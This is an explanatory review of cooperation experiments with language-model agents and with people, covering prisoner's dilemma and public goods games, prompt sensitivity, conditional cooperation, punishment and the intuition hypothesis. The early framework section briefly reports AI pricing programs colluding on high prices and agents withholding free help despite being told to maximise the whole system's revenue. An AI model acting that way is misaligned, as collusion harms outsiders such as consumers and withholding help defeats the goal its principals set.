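# Cooperation between AI agents toward common goals: evidence from human cooperation research and multi-agent experiments

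## What counts as cooperation, and how do experiments measure it?

Researchers who study cooperation between AI agents want to know whether autonomous AI systems will work together when it would benefit all of them, or the people they act for. Most of the agents in these studies are *language-model agents*, in which a language model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude repeatedly chooses from a set of actions, given a description of the situation and a memory of past events. Such agents already write software in teams, and buy and negotiate for users. To find out how they treat one another, researchers use games that economists and psychologists have long used to study human cooperation, along with shared work such as joint programming.

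Researchers use "cooperation" loosely. One agent may refuse to cooperate because it gains more by refusing. Another may try to cooperate and fail, and a third may withhold help it could have given at no loss to itself. These failures call for different remedies, so it helps to separate the situations in which they arise.

### Three situations

In a *social dilemma*, each party gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. For example, each fishing boat earns more by catching more, but if every boat does so, the fish run out. An agent that doesn't cooperate here may be perfectly competent, since it has chosen the option that benefits it more at the group's expense, which game theorists call *defection*.

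*Coordination* means fitting actions together when the parties already want the same outcome. Drivers, for example, hardly care whether traffic keeps left or right, but it matters a great deal to them that everyone picks the same side. Coordination can still fail even though nobody is tempted to cheat. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, showed this with two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They gave one extra training on the American rule that drivers pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, and the other on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Together, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 without the extra training.

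In the remaining situation, agents receive a common goal, and helping neither costs nor benefits the helper, as when someone forwards a document to a colleague. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, built a version with ten agents, each holding pieces of information that others need for their tasks. Sending a piece is free, and the sender keeps a copy. Only the agent that completes a task earns revenue, but the researchers instruct all ten to maximise the revenue of the whole system. Yadav and colleagues call this mismatch between the instruction and the individual payoff the *instruction-utility gap*. A purely selfish agent would be indifferent between sending and withholding, and an obedient one would always send. Self-interest therefore cannot explain why an agent withholds information here, although it can in a social dilemma.

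Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems by the agents' objectives and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate. *Miscoordination* is failure among agents with the same objective. *Conflict* is any failure among agents whose objectives partly differ, so it includes overfishing a shared lake as well as war. *Collusion* is cooperation that outsiders have good reason not to want, as when rival sellers' pricing programs settle on high prices. A high cooperation rate is therefore not good in itself, since the cooperation may be collusion.

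Social dilemmas belong under conflict, and the ambulance scenes under miscoordination. The free-help setting is harder to classify. The instructions give the agents one shared goal, which would make any shortfall miscoordination. But their individual scores give them no incentive to pursue that goal, and they can fall short by withholding help as well as through confusion. The classification matters because Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about others, but think conflict may get worse as capabilities improve. It is not obvious which forecast applies when agents withhold free help.

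### The prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game

Two games supply most of the numbers on social dilemmas. The *prisoner's dilemma* takes its name from a story about two suspects, each of whom can get a lighter sentence by betraying the other. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, a comparison of rules that might make cooperation pay, used these payoffs:

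| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2 each | you 0, other 3 |
| **You defect** | you 3, other 0 | 1 each |

A player who cooperates gives up 1 point, and the other player gains 2. If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 3 points and cooperating earns 2. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defection therefore *strictly dominates* cooperation, meaning that it earns more whatever the other player does. But two players who both defect get 1 point each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. Other experimenters use different numbers (5, 3, 1 and 0 are common), but the dilemma remains as long as the payoffs keep the same order.

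The *public goods game* is a social dilemma for groups. Each of *N* players starts with an endowment *e* and chooses how much of it, *c*, to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by a factor α and splits it equally among all the players, including any who put in nothing. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, write the payoff of player *i* as:

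$$\text{payoff}_i = (e - c_i) + \frac{\alpha}{N}\,(c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_N)$$

The first term is what the player kept, and the second is an equal share of the multiplied pool. If player *i* contributes one more unit while everyone else's contributions stay fixed, the kept amount falls by 1 and the pool grows by α, of which player *i* gets back α/*N*. Economists call this fraction the *marginal per-capita return*. Player *i*'s payoff therefore changes by α/*N* − 1. This is negative whenever the multiplier α is smaller than the number of players, *N*, in which case a self-interested player should not contribute the extra unit.

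That expression doesn't depend on the others' contributions, so giving nothing is the best choice whatever they do. Since every player faces the same calculation, the only Nash equilibrium is for nobody to give. But the group's total points equal *Ne* plus (α − 1) times everything in the pool before multiplication, so the total rises with every unit given as long as α is above 1. A multiplier between 1 and *N* therefore produces the dilemma.

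Take four players with 100 points each and a pool that doubles. The marginal per-capita return is 2/4, or 0.5, so a player who gives 100 points gets 50 of them back. If each player must give everything or nothing, the payoffs to any one player are these:

| How many of the other three give | You give | You keep |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 250 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 0 | 50 | 100 |

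If all four players give, each ends with 200 points. If one keeps, that player ends with 250 and the three givers with 150 each. If nobody gives, each ends with the 100 they started with. Whatever the others do, a player earns 50 points more by keeping than by giving, but leaves each of the other three with 50 points less. *Free-riding* means taking a share of what others contribute while contributing little or nothing.

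The temptation to free-ride varies between experiments. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used seven agents and a multiplier of 1.6, so a contributor gets back about 0.23 of each unit when everyone is in the same pool. In the three-player game of Tewolde and colleagues, a contributor gets back 0.5 of each unit, so contribution levels from the two experiments are not directly comparable.

### How an experiment with agents runs

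Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, used the four-player game above, and their procedure is typical. They first tell the model that it is taking part in a study, then give it the rules. There are three other participants, and everyone starts with 100 points. Option A contributes the points to a group project that doubles them and splits the result, while Option B keeps them. Everyone chooses at once, and the prompt describes everything else, including future interaction, as uncertain. The prompt doesn't name the game or use the word "cooperate".

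The model replies in text, so researchers have to extract its choice. Li and Shirado matched simple answers automatically and used GPT-4o to interpret longer ones. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter format, in which the model may answer only B or Y, for blue or yellow. When a reply is unreadable, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, ask again up to twice and record a defection if the reply is still unreadable, so parsing failures can lower measured cooperation but not raise it.

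A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so Li and Shirado ran 100 trials per condition and reported the cooperation rate, the share of trials in which the model chose Option A. When agents can give any amount, the usual measure is the average contribution as a fraction of the endowment. People cooperate in about 37 per cent of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, according to a meta-analysis that Affonso (2026) uses as a baseline in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*.

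In repeated games, researchers have to include the history of play in the prompt. In Li and Shirado's game, an agent that was the only one to give is told that it chose Option A, the three others chose Option B, it earned 50 points, and it now has another 100 to play with. Researchers also choose how much history to show. Tewolde and colleagues show the last three rounds. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues show five, but shuffle the players' identifiers every round, so an agent can see that somebody free-rode but can't track that player afterwards.

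Whether the players know when the game ends also matters. In a known last round nobody can retaliate, so defection is safe. If everyone will defect in the last round, there is no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Li and Shirado hid the number of rounds for this reason, and because a model's training data might have included the literature's recommendations for repeated games. Tewolde and colleagues gave each round an 80 per cent chance of leading to another, while Han and colleagues announced a ten-round game.

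Experiments also differ in who plays whom. In *self-play*, every player is a copy of the same model, which is how Han and colleagues ran all their games. Self-play is simple, but it cannot distinguish a model that always cooperates from one that plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then repeating its partner's last move, because both produce an unbroken run of cooperation. *Mixed groups*, in which different models or models and fixed scripts play together, can separate the two. Affonso paired 25 models with one another and with scripts such as tit-for-tat. A script follows the same rule against every model, so differences in the results come from the models.

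Experiments also differ in the goal researchers give an agent. Tewolde and colleagues instruct each model to maximise its own points, so an agent that defects in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma has followed its instructions correctly. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately leave the goal out, so a defection in their experiments reveals something about how the model behaves by default. Researchers report both kinds of result as "cooperation rates", and readers can easily confuse them.

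Many of the studies compare ordinary language models with *reasoning models*, such as OpenAI's o1, which developers train to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. In Li and Shirado's 2025 tests, o1 took 26 seconds on average to respond, while GPT-4o took under 2 seconds. The comparison interests researchers because David Rand and colleagues proposed in 2012 that people give on impulse and turn selfish when they stop to think. The two categories overlap, however. An ordinary model will also reason in steps if the prompt asks for it, and some newer models can run with reasoning on or off. Tewolde and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash both ways. Tewolde and colleagues also suspect that developers now train ordinary models on reasoning written by other models.

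### Limits of all such tests

Experimental economists pay human subjects according to the outcome so that their choices have consequences, but a language model is only given a sentence about points. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports that deleting the payment scheme from the prompt lowered a GPT model's score for the consistency of its choices by only 0.004, while a Qwen model became markedly less consistent as the imaginary stakes grew. The GPT result is only partly reassuring, because it would look the same if the model had never treated the payments as stakes. Han and colleagues found a more awkward problem in 2026, when they tested five commercial models. Multiplying every payoff by the same number shifted cooperation in all five, often in opposite directions, even though it leaves the strategic problem unchanged.

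The games are also well known. Textbooks and papers on the prisoner's dilemma are almost certainly in the training data, so a model may be recalling how the game goes. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, described a coordination game to 14 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and asked whether it resembled anything in social science. Most recognised it and knew the best move after a successful match. They doubt that disguising such a game with odd symbols would help. They would trust a wholly new game, but it is hard to invent one that also allows agents to be compared with people.

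One way around this is to keep the familiar game but change the payoffs. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, August 2026) did this with small models that run on a single graphics card. In a version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma where cooperating always earned more, Qwen3-32B always cooperated for nine rounds, then defected in 32 per cent of final rounds. This looks like the textbook last-round defection, even though defecting no longer earned more. But a model's ability to name the game did not predict how it behaved, so recognition alone does not explain the results.

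Sensitivity to how prompts are written may be the most troublesome limit of these experiments in practice. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, May 2026) reports tests in which two copies of a model played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the same character description, laid out as either a paragraph or a bulleted list. GPT-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list. The layout changed cooperation by about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 in DeepSeek-V3.2. Describing the game in moral terms raised cooperation, while changing the format of the game history mostly moved it by less than 10 points. Language can matter too. In the public goods games of *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), cooperation often fell more steeply with Vietnamese prompts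 than with English ones.

Not every change in presentation has such effects. Bin Tareaf found that reversing the order of the two options lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate by 58 points, but that changes to presentation alone significantly affected behaviour in only 8 of 71 comparisons. Changes to content, such as adding a selfish persona or an instruction to reason step by step, did so in 56 of 111. Randomising the option labels, as Affonso does, removes one accidental influence on the results, but a cooperation rate from one model and one prompt is still weak evidence about agents in general. Comparisons that change one thing and hold the wording fixed are safer, though the size of the difference may itself depend on the wording chosen.

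## Why do people cooperate in groups, and why does it fade?

A self-interested player should contribute nothing to a public goods game, yet people playing for real money do contribute. Affonso uses a human benchmark of 37.7 per cent of the endowment, an average across games with quite different rules. Zelmer (2003), in *Linear Public Goods Experiments*, combined 27 studies covering 711 groups and found that people give more when the marginal per-capita return is higher, when they can talk to one another, and when the same group stays together. They give less when some players start out richer than others, and when they have played before. The effect of the return may depend on repetition. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* (2024) found that raising the return did not significantly increase contributions when people decided only once.

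Contributions also fall steeply over repeated rounds, which an average doesn't show. *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments* (Andreoni, 1995) reports that people usually start by giving about half their endowment and give 15 to 25 per cent by the tenth round. Human cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is similarly low in the last round, typically between 10 and 20 per cent. Figures from a single round and from round ten are therefore very different benchmarks, even for the same game.

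Reputation cannot fully explain the early generosity, because people also give when experimenters reshuffle the groups every round. Researchers have debated two other explanations. One is that many people are willing to give as long as others do, and cut back when others give less than they expected. The other is that many players give at first because they misunderstand the payoffs, not because they mean to be generous, and give less as they learn how to earn more.

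### Giving slightly less than the others

*Conditional cooperation* means contributing more when others contribute more, or when one expects them to. It is hard to measure in a repeated game, because players may respond generously only to keep others giving. *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) avoided this problem by having 44 students in Zurich play just once, in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens to keep or put into a shared pool, and each token in the pool paid 0.4 tokens to every group member. Unlike the time-pressure experiments on Rand's claim, this one had no time limit.

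Each student chose an ordinary contribution and also filled in a table with 21 entries, stating how much they would give if the other three gave an average of 0 tokens, 1 token, and so on up to 20. A die throw then picked one member of each group whose contribution would be set by their table, while the other three gave their ordinary contributions. If those three gave 4, 6 and 8 tokens, the fourth student gave the amount they had entered for an average of 6. Any entry could therefore cost a student real money, and because there was only one round, they could not give more in the hope of earning goodwill for later.

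Twenty-two of the 44 students were conditional cooperators, who gave more as the others gave more. Thirteen gave nothing, whatever the others gave. Six roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens, then gave less as the others gave more, and the remaining three fitted none of these patterns. Even the conditional cooperators were somewhat selfish. Four of them matched the others exactly, and 12 per cent of the group's entries were higher than what the others gave.

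A shortfall like this compounds when the game repeats. Suppose that everyone starts by giving 8 tokens, and from then on gives a fixed fraction *k* of what the others averaged in the previous round. The contribution in round *t* is then:

$$c_t = 8\,k^{\,t-1}$$

If *k* is 1, contributions stay at 8 tokens. If *k* is 0.9, they fall to about 3 by round ten, even though nobody in the group is a free rider. They fall faster in a group with one free rider and three people who match exactly. Each matcher sees two contributions and a zero, so the matchers' giving shrinks by a third every round.

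| Round | All match exactly | All give 90% of the others' average | Three exact matchers, one free rider (tokens per matcher) | Average rule from the Zurich students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 7.2 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 8.0 | 5.2 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 3.1 | 0.2 | 1.7 |

The last column comes from a larger experiment with 140 Zurich students. *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) used it to test whether this process explains the decline. On average, the students' tables followed the rule 0.956 + 0.425 × the others' average. Under that rule, contributions settle at about 1.7 tokens rather than zero, because 0.956 / (1 − 0.425) is the point where people give exactly what the others give.

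The same students also played ten rounds in groups that changed every round, and in each round they stated how much they expected the others to give. Contributions fell in all six sessions. They fell more slowly than in the last column because students only partly updated their expectations after each round. A student's new expectation was roughly 57 per cent of the old one plus 42 per cent of what the others had just given.

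Fischbacher and Gächter then simulated the game. When the simulated players gave exactly what they expected from others, contributions hardly changed, so players becoming pessimistic on their own can't be the cause of the decline. When the players followed both their expectations and the students' actual tables, the simulation closely matched the real decline. Making all the players identical, with each following the average rule, made little difference until the last rounds, when simulated contributions levelled off but real ones kept falling.

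From this they conclude that free riders only speed up a decline that would happen without them. The simulation supports this less strongly than it appears to, because they seem to have estimated the average rule from all the students. Free riders made up 23 per cent of those students, and their zero contributions pull the average down. Making the players identical therefore spreads the free riders' influence over everyone instead of removing it. The 90 per cent column supports the conclusion better because it includes no free riders, but its figures were calculated rather than observed in real players.

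### Misunderstanding the payoffs

In the standard public goods game, the selfish choice is to give nothing, so a confused player can err only by giving too much, which looks like kindness.

Andreoni tried to separate kindness from confusion by removing the reasons to be kind. He had 120 students play ten rounds in groups of five, with 60 tokens each and a marginal per-capita return of 0.5. He paid a third of them by how their earnings ranked within the group, from 95 cents for the highest earner to 65 cents for the lowest. Giving nothing was still each player's best choice, but cooperation no longer made the group richer because the total prize was fixed. Andreoni reasoned that anyone who still gave had probably misunderstood the game. Another third saw their rank but kept their ordinary earnings, which separated the effect of knowing one's rank from that of being paid for it.

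| Share of endowment given (%) | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard game | 56.0 | 48.1 | 26.5 | 44.1 |
| Standard pay, rank shown | 45.8 | 23.1 | 9.0 | 22.8 |
| Pay by rank | 32.7 | 9.2 | 5.4 | 12.6 |

Andreoni attributed 43 per cent of cooperation to kindness and 33 per cent to confusion, counting the people who gave anything rather than the tokens they gave. The rest could have been either. Confusion accounted for 81 per cent of cooperation in the first round but 14 per cent in the last. Kindness grew over the first half of the game and then shrank. Andreoni's interpretation was that people worked out the payoffs, tried to cooperate anyway, and gave up when others didn't join in. But the share he couldn't classify reached 54 per cent in round nine, so the evidence is weakest in the later rounds, when people should be giving up.

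Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, tested the role of confusion more directly by using computer partners. Twenty students played in ordinary groups of four, while 32 others each played with three computers. The second group knew that their partners were computers and knew, before choosing, how much the computers would give. Contributing could not benefit any participant, but these students still contributed 28.6 per cent of their tokens, compared with 52.8 per cent in the human groups. By that measure, confusion again explains about half of all giving.

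Houser and Kurzban disagree with Andreoni, however, about why contributions decline. In their experiment, contributions fell from 46 to 14 per cent with computer partners, but only from 62 to 51 per cent with human ones. Since the gap between the two widened, they concluded that fading confusion could explain the entire decline. But their human groups were unusual. There were only five groups, they stayed together throughout, and their contributions fell by less than a fifth, compared with about half in Andreoni's standard groups. Because these groups kept cooperating, their members had little to be disappointed about.

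A much larger experiment varied what people saw after each round. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, divided 616 participants in Lausanne into groups of four. Some groups saw only what the others had contributed, some saw only their own earnings, some saw both and some saw neither. Contributions fell faster among people who saw only their earnings than among those who saw only the others' contributions. The difference was 1.7 percentage points per round, or about 14 points over nine rounds. This fits the explanation that people learn how to earn more, which requires seeing their earnings, better than the explanation that they are disappointed conditional cooperators, who should react to what others contribute.

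A running display of their own earnings may also make people care more about money. In Andreoni's experiment, just showing people their rank halved what they gave. This objection has less force against *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* (2022), in which people learned to give less even when their partners were computers playing at random, so there were no other people in their groups to be disappointed in.

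The computer tests also cast doubt on the contribution tables. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West reported in 2016 that about half of their participants planned to give more when their computer partners gave more, about the same share as with human partners. Fairness is no reason to match a computer's contributions, so some of the people whom the tables classify as conditional cooperators may wrongly believe that the most profitable contribution depends on what others give.

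Wang and colleagues (2024) required participants to answer a quiz about the payoffs correctly before playing. They found that only 2.5 to 4 per cent misunderstood the game, and concluded that confusion cannot explain cooperation. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, pointed out that 74 per cent of the participants in one of the two studies passed the quiz but failed Burton-Chellew's comprehension question. In Burton-Chellew and Guérin's wording, this question asks whether players who want to maximise their earnings should make their contribution depend on what others give, and the correct answer is no. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, added that Wang and colleagues couldn't show that the quiz had made the difference, because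 they had no comparison group that got the usual, lighter instructions.

Confusion clearly explains much of the apparent generosity in these games, particularly in the first rounds, but it can't explain all of it. The students in Arizona gave nearly twice as much to people as to computers. Fischbacher and Gächter also cite a 1988 experiment in which cooperation recovered when the game restarted, which is odd if the players had simply learned that giving loses money. Researchers still haven't settled how much of the decline comes from learning and how much from disappointment, and the answer probably depends on how well the experimenters explain the game.

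### What keeps people giving

In a public goods game without punishment, a conditional cooperator who resents a free rider can only respond by giving less, which hurts the other cooperators just as much. Punishment lets players target the free rider. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) let players pay to reduce one another's earnings. Players punished free riders heavily even when they could gain nothing by doing so, and the further a free rider's contribution fell below the group's standard, the more that free rider lost.

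In *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002), the same researchers had 240 students play in groups of four, regrouped so that no two people met twice. Each token a player spent on punishment took three from the target. About 84 per cent of the students punished at least once. In the final round, roughly three quarters gave at least 15 of their 20 tokens when punishment was possible, and roughly three quarters gave 5 or fewer when it was not. Since the punishers would never meet their targets again, any improvement in the targets' behaviour benefited other people.

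Punishment is expensive. If four people have 20 tokens each and every token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to each of them, the group gains 48 tokens per round when everyone gives everything instead of nothing. Each token spent on punishment takes three more from the target, so the group loses four, and spending twelve in a round would wipe out the entire gain. The cost matters less if the threat of punishment eventually becomes enough to keep people contributing. Gächter, Renner and Sefton found in *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (2008) that punishment left groups better off when the game lasted 50 rounds, but not when it lasted ten.

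Punishment also creates a new social dilemma, which economists call *second-order*. Everybody benefits when somebody disciplines a free rider, but only the punisher gives something up to do it, so each player would prefer to leave the punishing to others. People seem to punish anyway, though a purely self-interested player in a group whose members keep changing wouldn't.

People sometimes punish generous contributors as well as free riders. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran the same experiment with comparable groups in 16 places around the world (*Antisocial Punishment across Societies*, 2008). In some places people punished almost nobody but low contributors, while in others they punished high contributors just as heavily, and in several of those this cancelled the benefit of having punishment. Punishing generous people was more common in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms against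 things like tax evasion. Most of the early punishment experiments took place in Switzerland, which now looks like a favourable setting.

Because punishment is costly and open to abuse, people might avoid groups that allow it. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach tested this in 2006 by letting participants choose, every round, between a group whose members could punish and reward one another and a group without sanctions. Most first chose the group without sanctions, but they moved to the other group as the game went on. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, who later adapted the design for AI agents, report that 92.9 per cent of the human participants were in the sanctioning group by the end. Contributions there averaged 18.3 of 20 tokens, and people punished about 1.7 times as often as they rewarded.

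Early on, the sanctioning group may have attracted the more cooperative people, which would make sanctions look more effective than they are. That can't explain the high contributions in later rounds, when almost everyone had joined and 86 per cent of participants still gave at least 15 tokens.

Groups can also cooperate well without fines. Zelmer's meta-analysis of public goods games found that talking before play helps people cooperate even when their promises aren't binding. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) pooled 45 comparisons and found that communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation, a large effect for social psychology. The effect was 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages. Self-interested players should ignore such talk, since breaking a promise carries no penalty, but conditional cooperators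 have reason to listen because a believable promise raises what they expect others to give.

Reputation discourages free-riding because people who free-ride can lose out later, with different partners. Milinski, Semmann and Krambeck showed this in *Reputation helps solve the 'tragedy of the commons'* (2002), using groups of six students. Some groups alternated between a public goods game and a second game, in which players could give money to someone who could not return it directly but whose past choices they could see. People who had contributed little to the pool received less help in the second game, and contributions to the pool stayed high. In groups that played the public goods rounds one after another, contributions fell, as they usually do. Contributions also fell once players knew that no more rounds of the helping game would follow.

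## Are people cooperative by intuition and selfish on reflection?

Reputation explains why people cooperate when others may reward them for it later, but many also give in anonymous, single-round games, where nobody can. David Rand, then a psychologist at Harvard, proposed that they do so out of habit. He argued that because cooperating usually benefits people in daily life, they start out cooperative in the laboratory too, and turn selfish only if they stop to think about the game. If so, people should give more when hurried and less when made to wait. Researchers have since tested this on more than 20,000 people.

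### The original studies

Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012), in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, reported ten studies. In one, 212 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, played a public goods game in which the experimenters doubled the money in the shared pool. People who decided within 10 seconds gave about 67 per cent of their money, and those who took longer gave about 53 per cent, according to Yong (2012), in *Quick intuitive decisions foster more charity and cooperation than slow calculated ones*. Rand's team found the same link between speed and cooperation in four of its earlier experiments, in which college students had played various games.

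These are only correlations, and people take longer when they feel torn, so a slow choice may reflect conflict rather than careful reasoning. Cone and Rand (2014), in *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas*, later gave this as the likely reason studies of decision time contradict one another.

The team therefore controlled decision time in two experiments, one online (Study 6) and one with students in a laboratory (Study 7). Half the participants had to decide within 10 seconds, and the other half had to wait at least 10 seconds. In both experiments, the hurried participants gave more. The gap in the laboratory was 15.3 percentage points, counting only people who followed their timing instructions. Excluding the others later became the main point of dispute.

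The team also tried to change how people thought without using time limits. Before playing, participants wrote a paragraph about a time when intuition had served them well or careful reasoning had misled them, or about a time when reasoning had served them well or intuition had misled them. Those who had written in favour of intuition gave more. In Study 9, this effect appeared only among people who had never taken part in a similar experiment. In Study 10, the link between intuition and giving depended on how cooperative people found those around them in everyday life.

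Rand explains these findings with the *social heuristics hypothesis*, which holds that people learn rules of thumb for social situations from what has usually worked for them. "We internalize cooperation as the right way to behave," Rand told the Harvard Gazette, in *Rapid acts of kindness* (2012). Someone whose everyday dealings reward cooperation will tend to cooperate without thinking, while someone who is regularly let down will not. Reflection moves everybody towards whatever earns them the most in the situation at hand. In a one-shot anonymous game that is always defection, so reflection can only lower cooperation there, but it need not do so in a repeated game, where a partner can reciprocate.

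Rand predicts weaker effects among people who have little trust in others, and among people who have played enough economic games to learn that being selfish in them earns more money, so the claim is not that people are born kind.

### How a cooperative habit could evolve

Bear and Rand turned the hypothesis into a mathematical model in 2016. *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation* (Mosleh and Rand, 2018) describes how the model works and extends it to social networks.

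Agents meet in pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma, in which a cooperator gives up *c* and the partner gains *b* (1 and 4 in the simulations). A pair plays indefinitely with probability *p* and only once with probability 1 − *p*. Each agent either always defects or plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. In a repeated encounter, two tit-for-tat players each earn *b* − *c* per round. Any other pairing earns almost nothing in the long run, because cooperation doesn't last past the first round. In a one-shot encounter, an agent keeps *c* by defecting, whatever the partner does.

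An agent acting on intuition can't tell the two kinds of encounter apart, so it responds to both in the same way. Deliberating reveals which kind it faces, but reduces its payoff by an amount that the model draws at random between 0 and 1 for each encounter. Each agent inherits a threshold *T*, the largest reduction it will accept in order to deliberate, along with an intuitive response, a considered response to one-shot encounters and another to repeated ones. Successful agents are copied more often, through reproduction or imitation, and occasional mutations introduce new combinations of traits.

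In a population where anyone can meet anyone, one of two strategies takes over. *Intuitive defectors* always defect and never deliberate. *Dual-process cooperators* cooperate by default, but deliberate when doing so takes little enough effort, and defect if they discover the encounter is a one-off.

It is easy to work out how much deliberation is worth to a dual-process cooperator. If the encounter turns out to be repeated, it would have cooperated anyway, so it gains nothing by finding out. If the encounter is one-shot, which happens with probability 1 − *p*, it saves *c* by switching to defection. The most it should pay is therefore:

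$$T = c\,(1-p)$$

When *c* is 1, a dual-process cooperator deliberates in a fraction 1 − *p* of its encounters, and cooperates by habit in the rest. To see when this strategy beats intuitive defection, suppose that half the population follows each. The average payoffs per encounter are then:

$$\text{cooperator} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[3p + 2p(1-p) - (1-p)^2\right] \qquad \text{defector} = 2p(1-p)$$

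The cooperator's first term is what it earns in repeated encounters with other cooperators. The second is its net gain in one-shot encounters, where it sometimes receives help and sometimes gives it, and the last is the payoff it gives up to deliberate. The defector earns only by exploiting cooperators who do not deliberate in one-shot encounters.

| Chance that an encounter is repeated (*p*) | How often a dual-process cooperator deliberates | Its average payoff | Intuitive defector's average payoff |
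|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | −0.17 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 80% | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 1.34 | 0.32 |

The two strategies do equally well when *p* is about 0.30. Above that, the gains from habitual cooperation outweigh the losses when it is a mistake. As repeated encounters become more common, it is less worthwhile to check whether a particular encounter will be repeated, so cooperators deliberate less and cooperate more, even with strangers they will never meet again.

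Mosleh and Rand found that cooperation takes over at lower values of *p* when agents on a network meet only a few neighbours, because cooperators cluster and mostly help one another. If each agent has fewer than *b*/*c* (here four) neighbours, cooperation prevails however rare repeated encounters are.

*A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation* (2017) reports Bear and Rand's earlier conclusion that natural selection never favours the reverse type, which defects by impulse and cooperates after thinking. This conclusion depends on how the costs of deliberation are distributed. Mosleh and Rand acknowledge that the reverse type can succeed under other distributions. They add that if intuition is at all sensitive to context, a strategy that distinguishes one-shot from repeated encounters without deliberating can win. The model therefore shows that Rand's hypothesis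 is coherent, but only experiments can show whether it describes people.

### Twenty-one laboratories and a missed deadline

Tinghög and colleagues raised the first doubts in 2013, when they tried three times to reproduce the online experiment and found no effect. They also reanalysed the original data, including participants who had not kept to the time limit, and found no significant difference in either experiment on its own. Rand, Greene and Nowak replied that the difference was significant when the two experiments were combined, at 6.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.1 to 10.9).

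*Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?* (Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester, 2014) reports five more experiments on Mechanical Turk. In one, 286 people played with either humans or computers that contributed at random. If intuitive cooperation is a social habit, hurrying people should matter only when they play with humans, but it made no significant difference in either case. The researchers suspected that their detailed instructions had made everybody reflect, so they copied the original instructions and then, one step at a time, the original response slider and timing procedure, but the effect still didn't appear. Of the eight comparisons, four differed in the same direction as Rand's, three differed in the opposite direction and one showed no difference.

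Rand and colleagues had already seen the effect shrink in their own Mechanical Turk studies, and they suggested that experience with the games was the reason. By 2013 the typical American worker on the site reported having played ten public goods games, and might have unlearned the habit of cooperating. Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester doubted this, because if a lifetime of cooperation creates the habit, one earlier experiment shouldn't erase it, yet Rand's measure counted anyone who had played even once as experienced. Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester's last experiment admitted only newcomers, and those who were hurried gave slightly less than the others, although only 74 people remained after exclusions.

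Cone and Rand tested the experience explanation by making the game look unfamiliar, which should bring the effect back if familiarity had weakened it. They gave 751 people the same payoffs, described either as a group project or as a competition against three opponents. With everyone included in the analysis, time pressure raised giving in the competition but not in the group project. This also counts against the idea that hurried people do what the situation seems to call for, because a competition hardly calls for generosity. But the study still found no effect in the group project, the standard version of the game and the subject of most of the debate.

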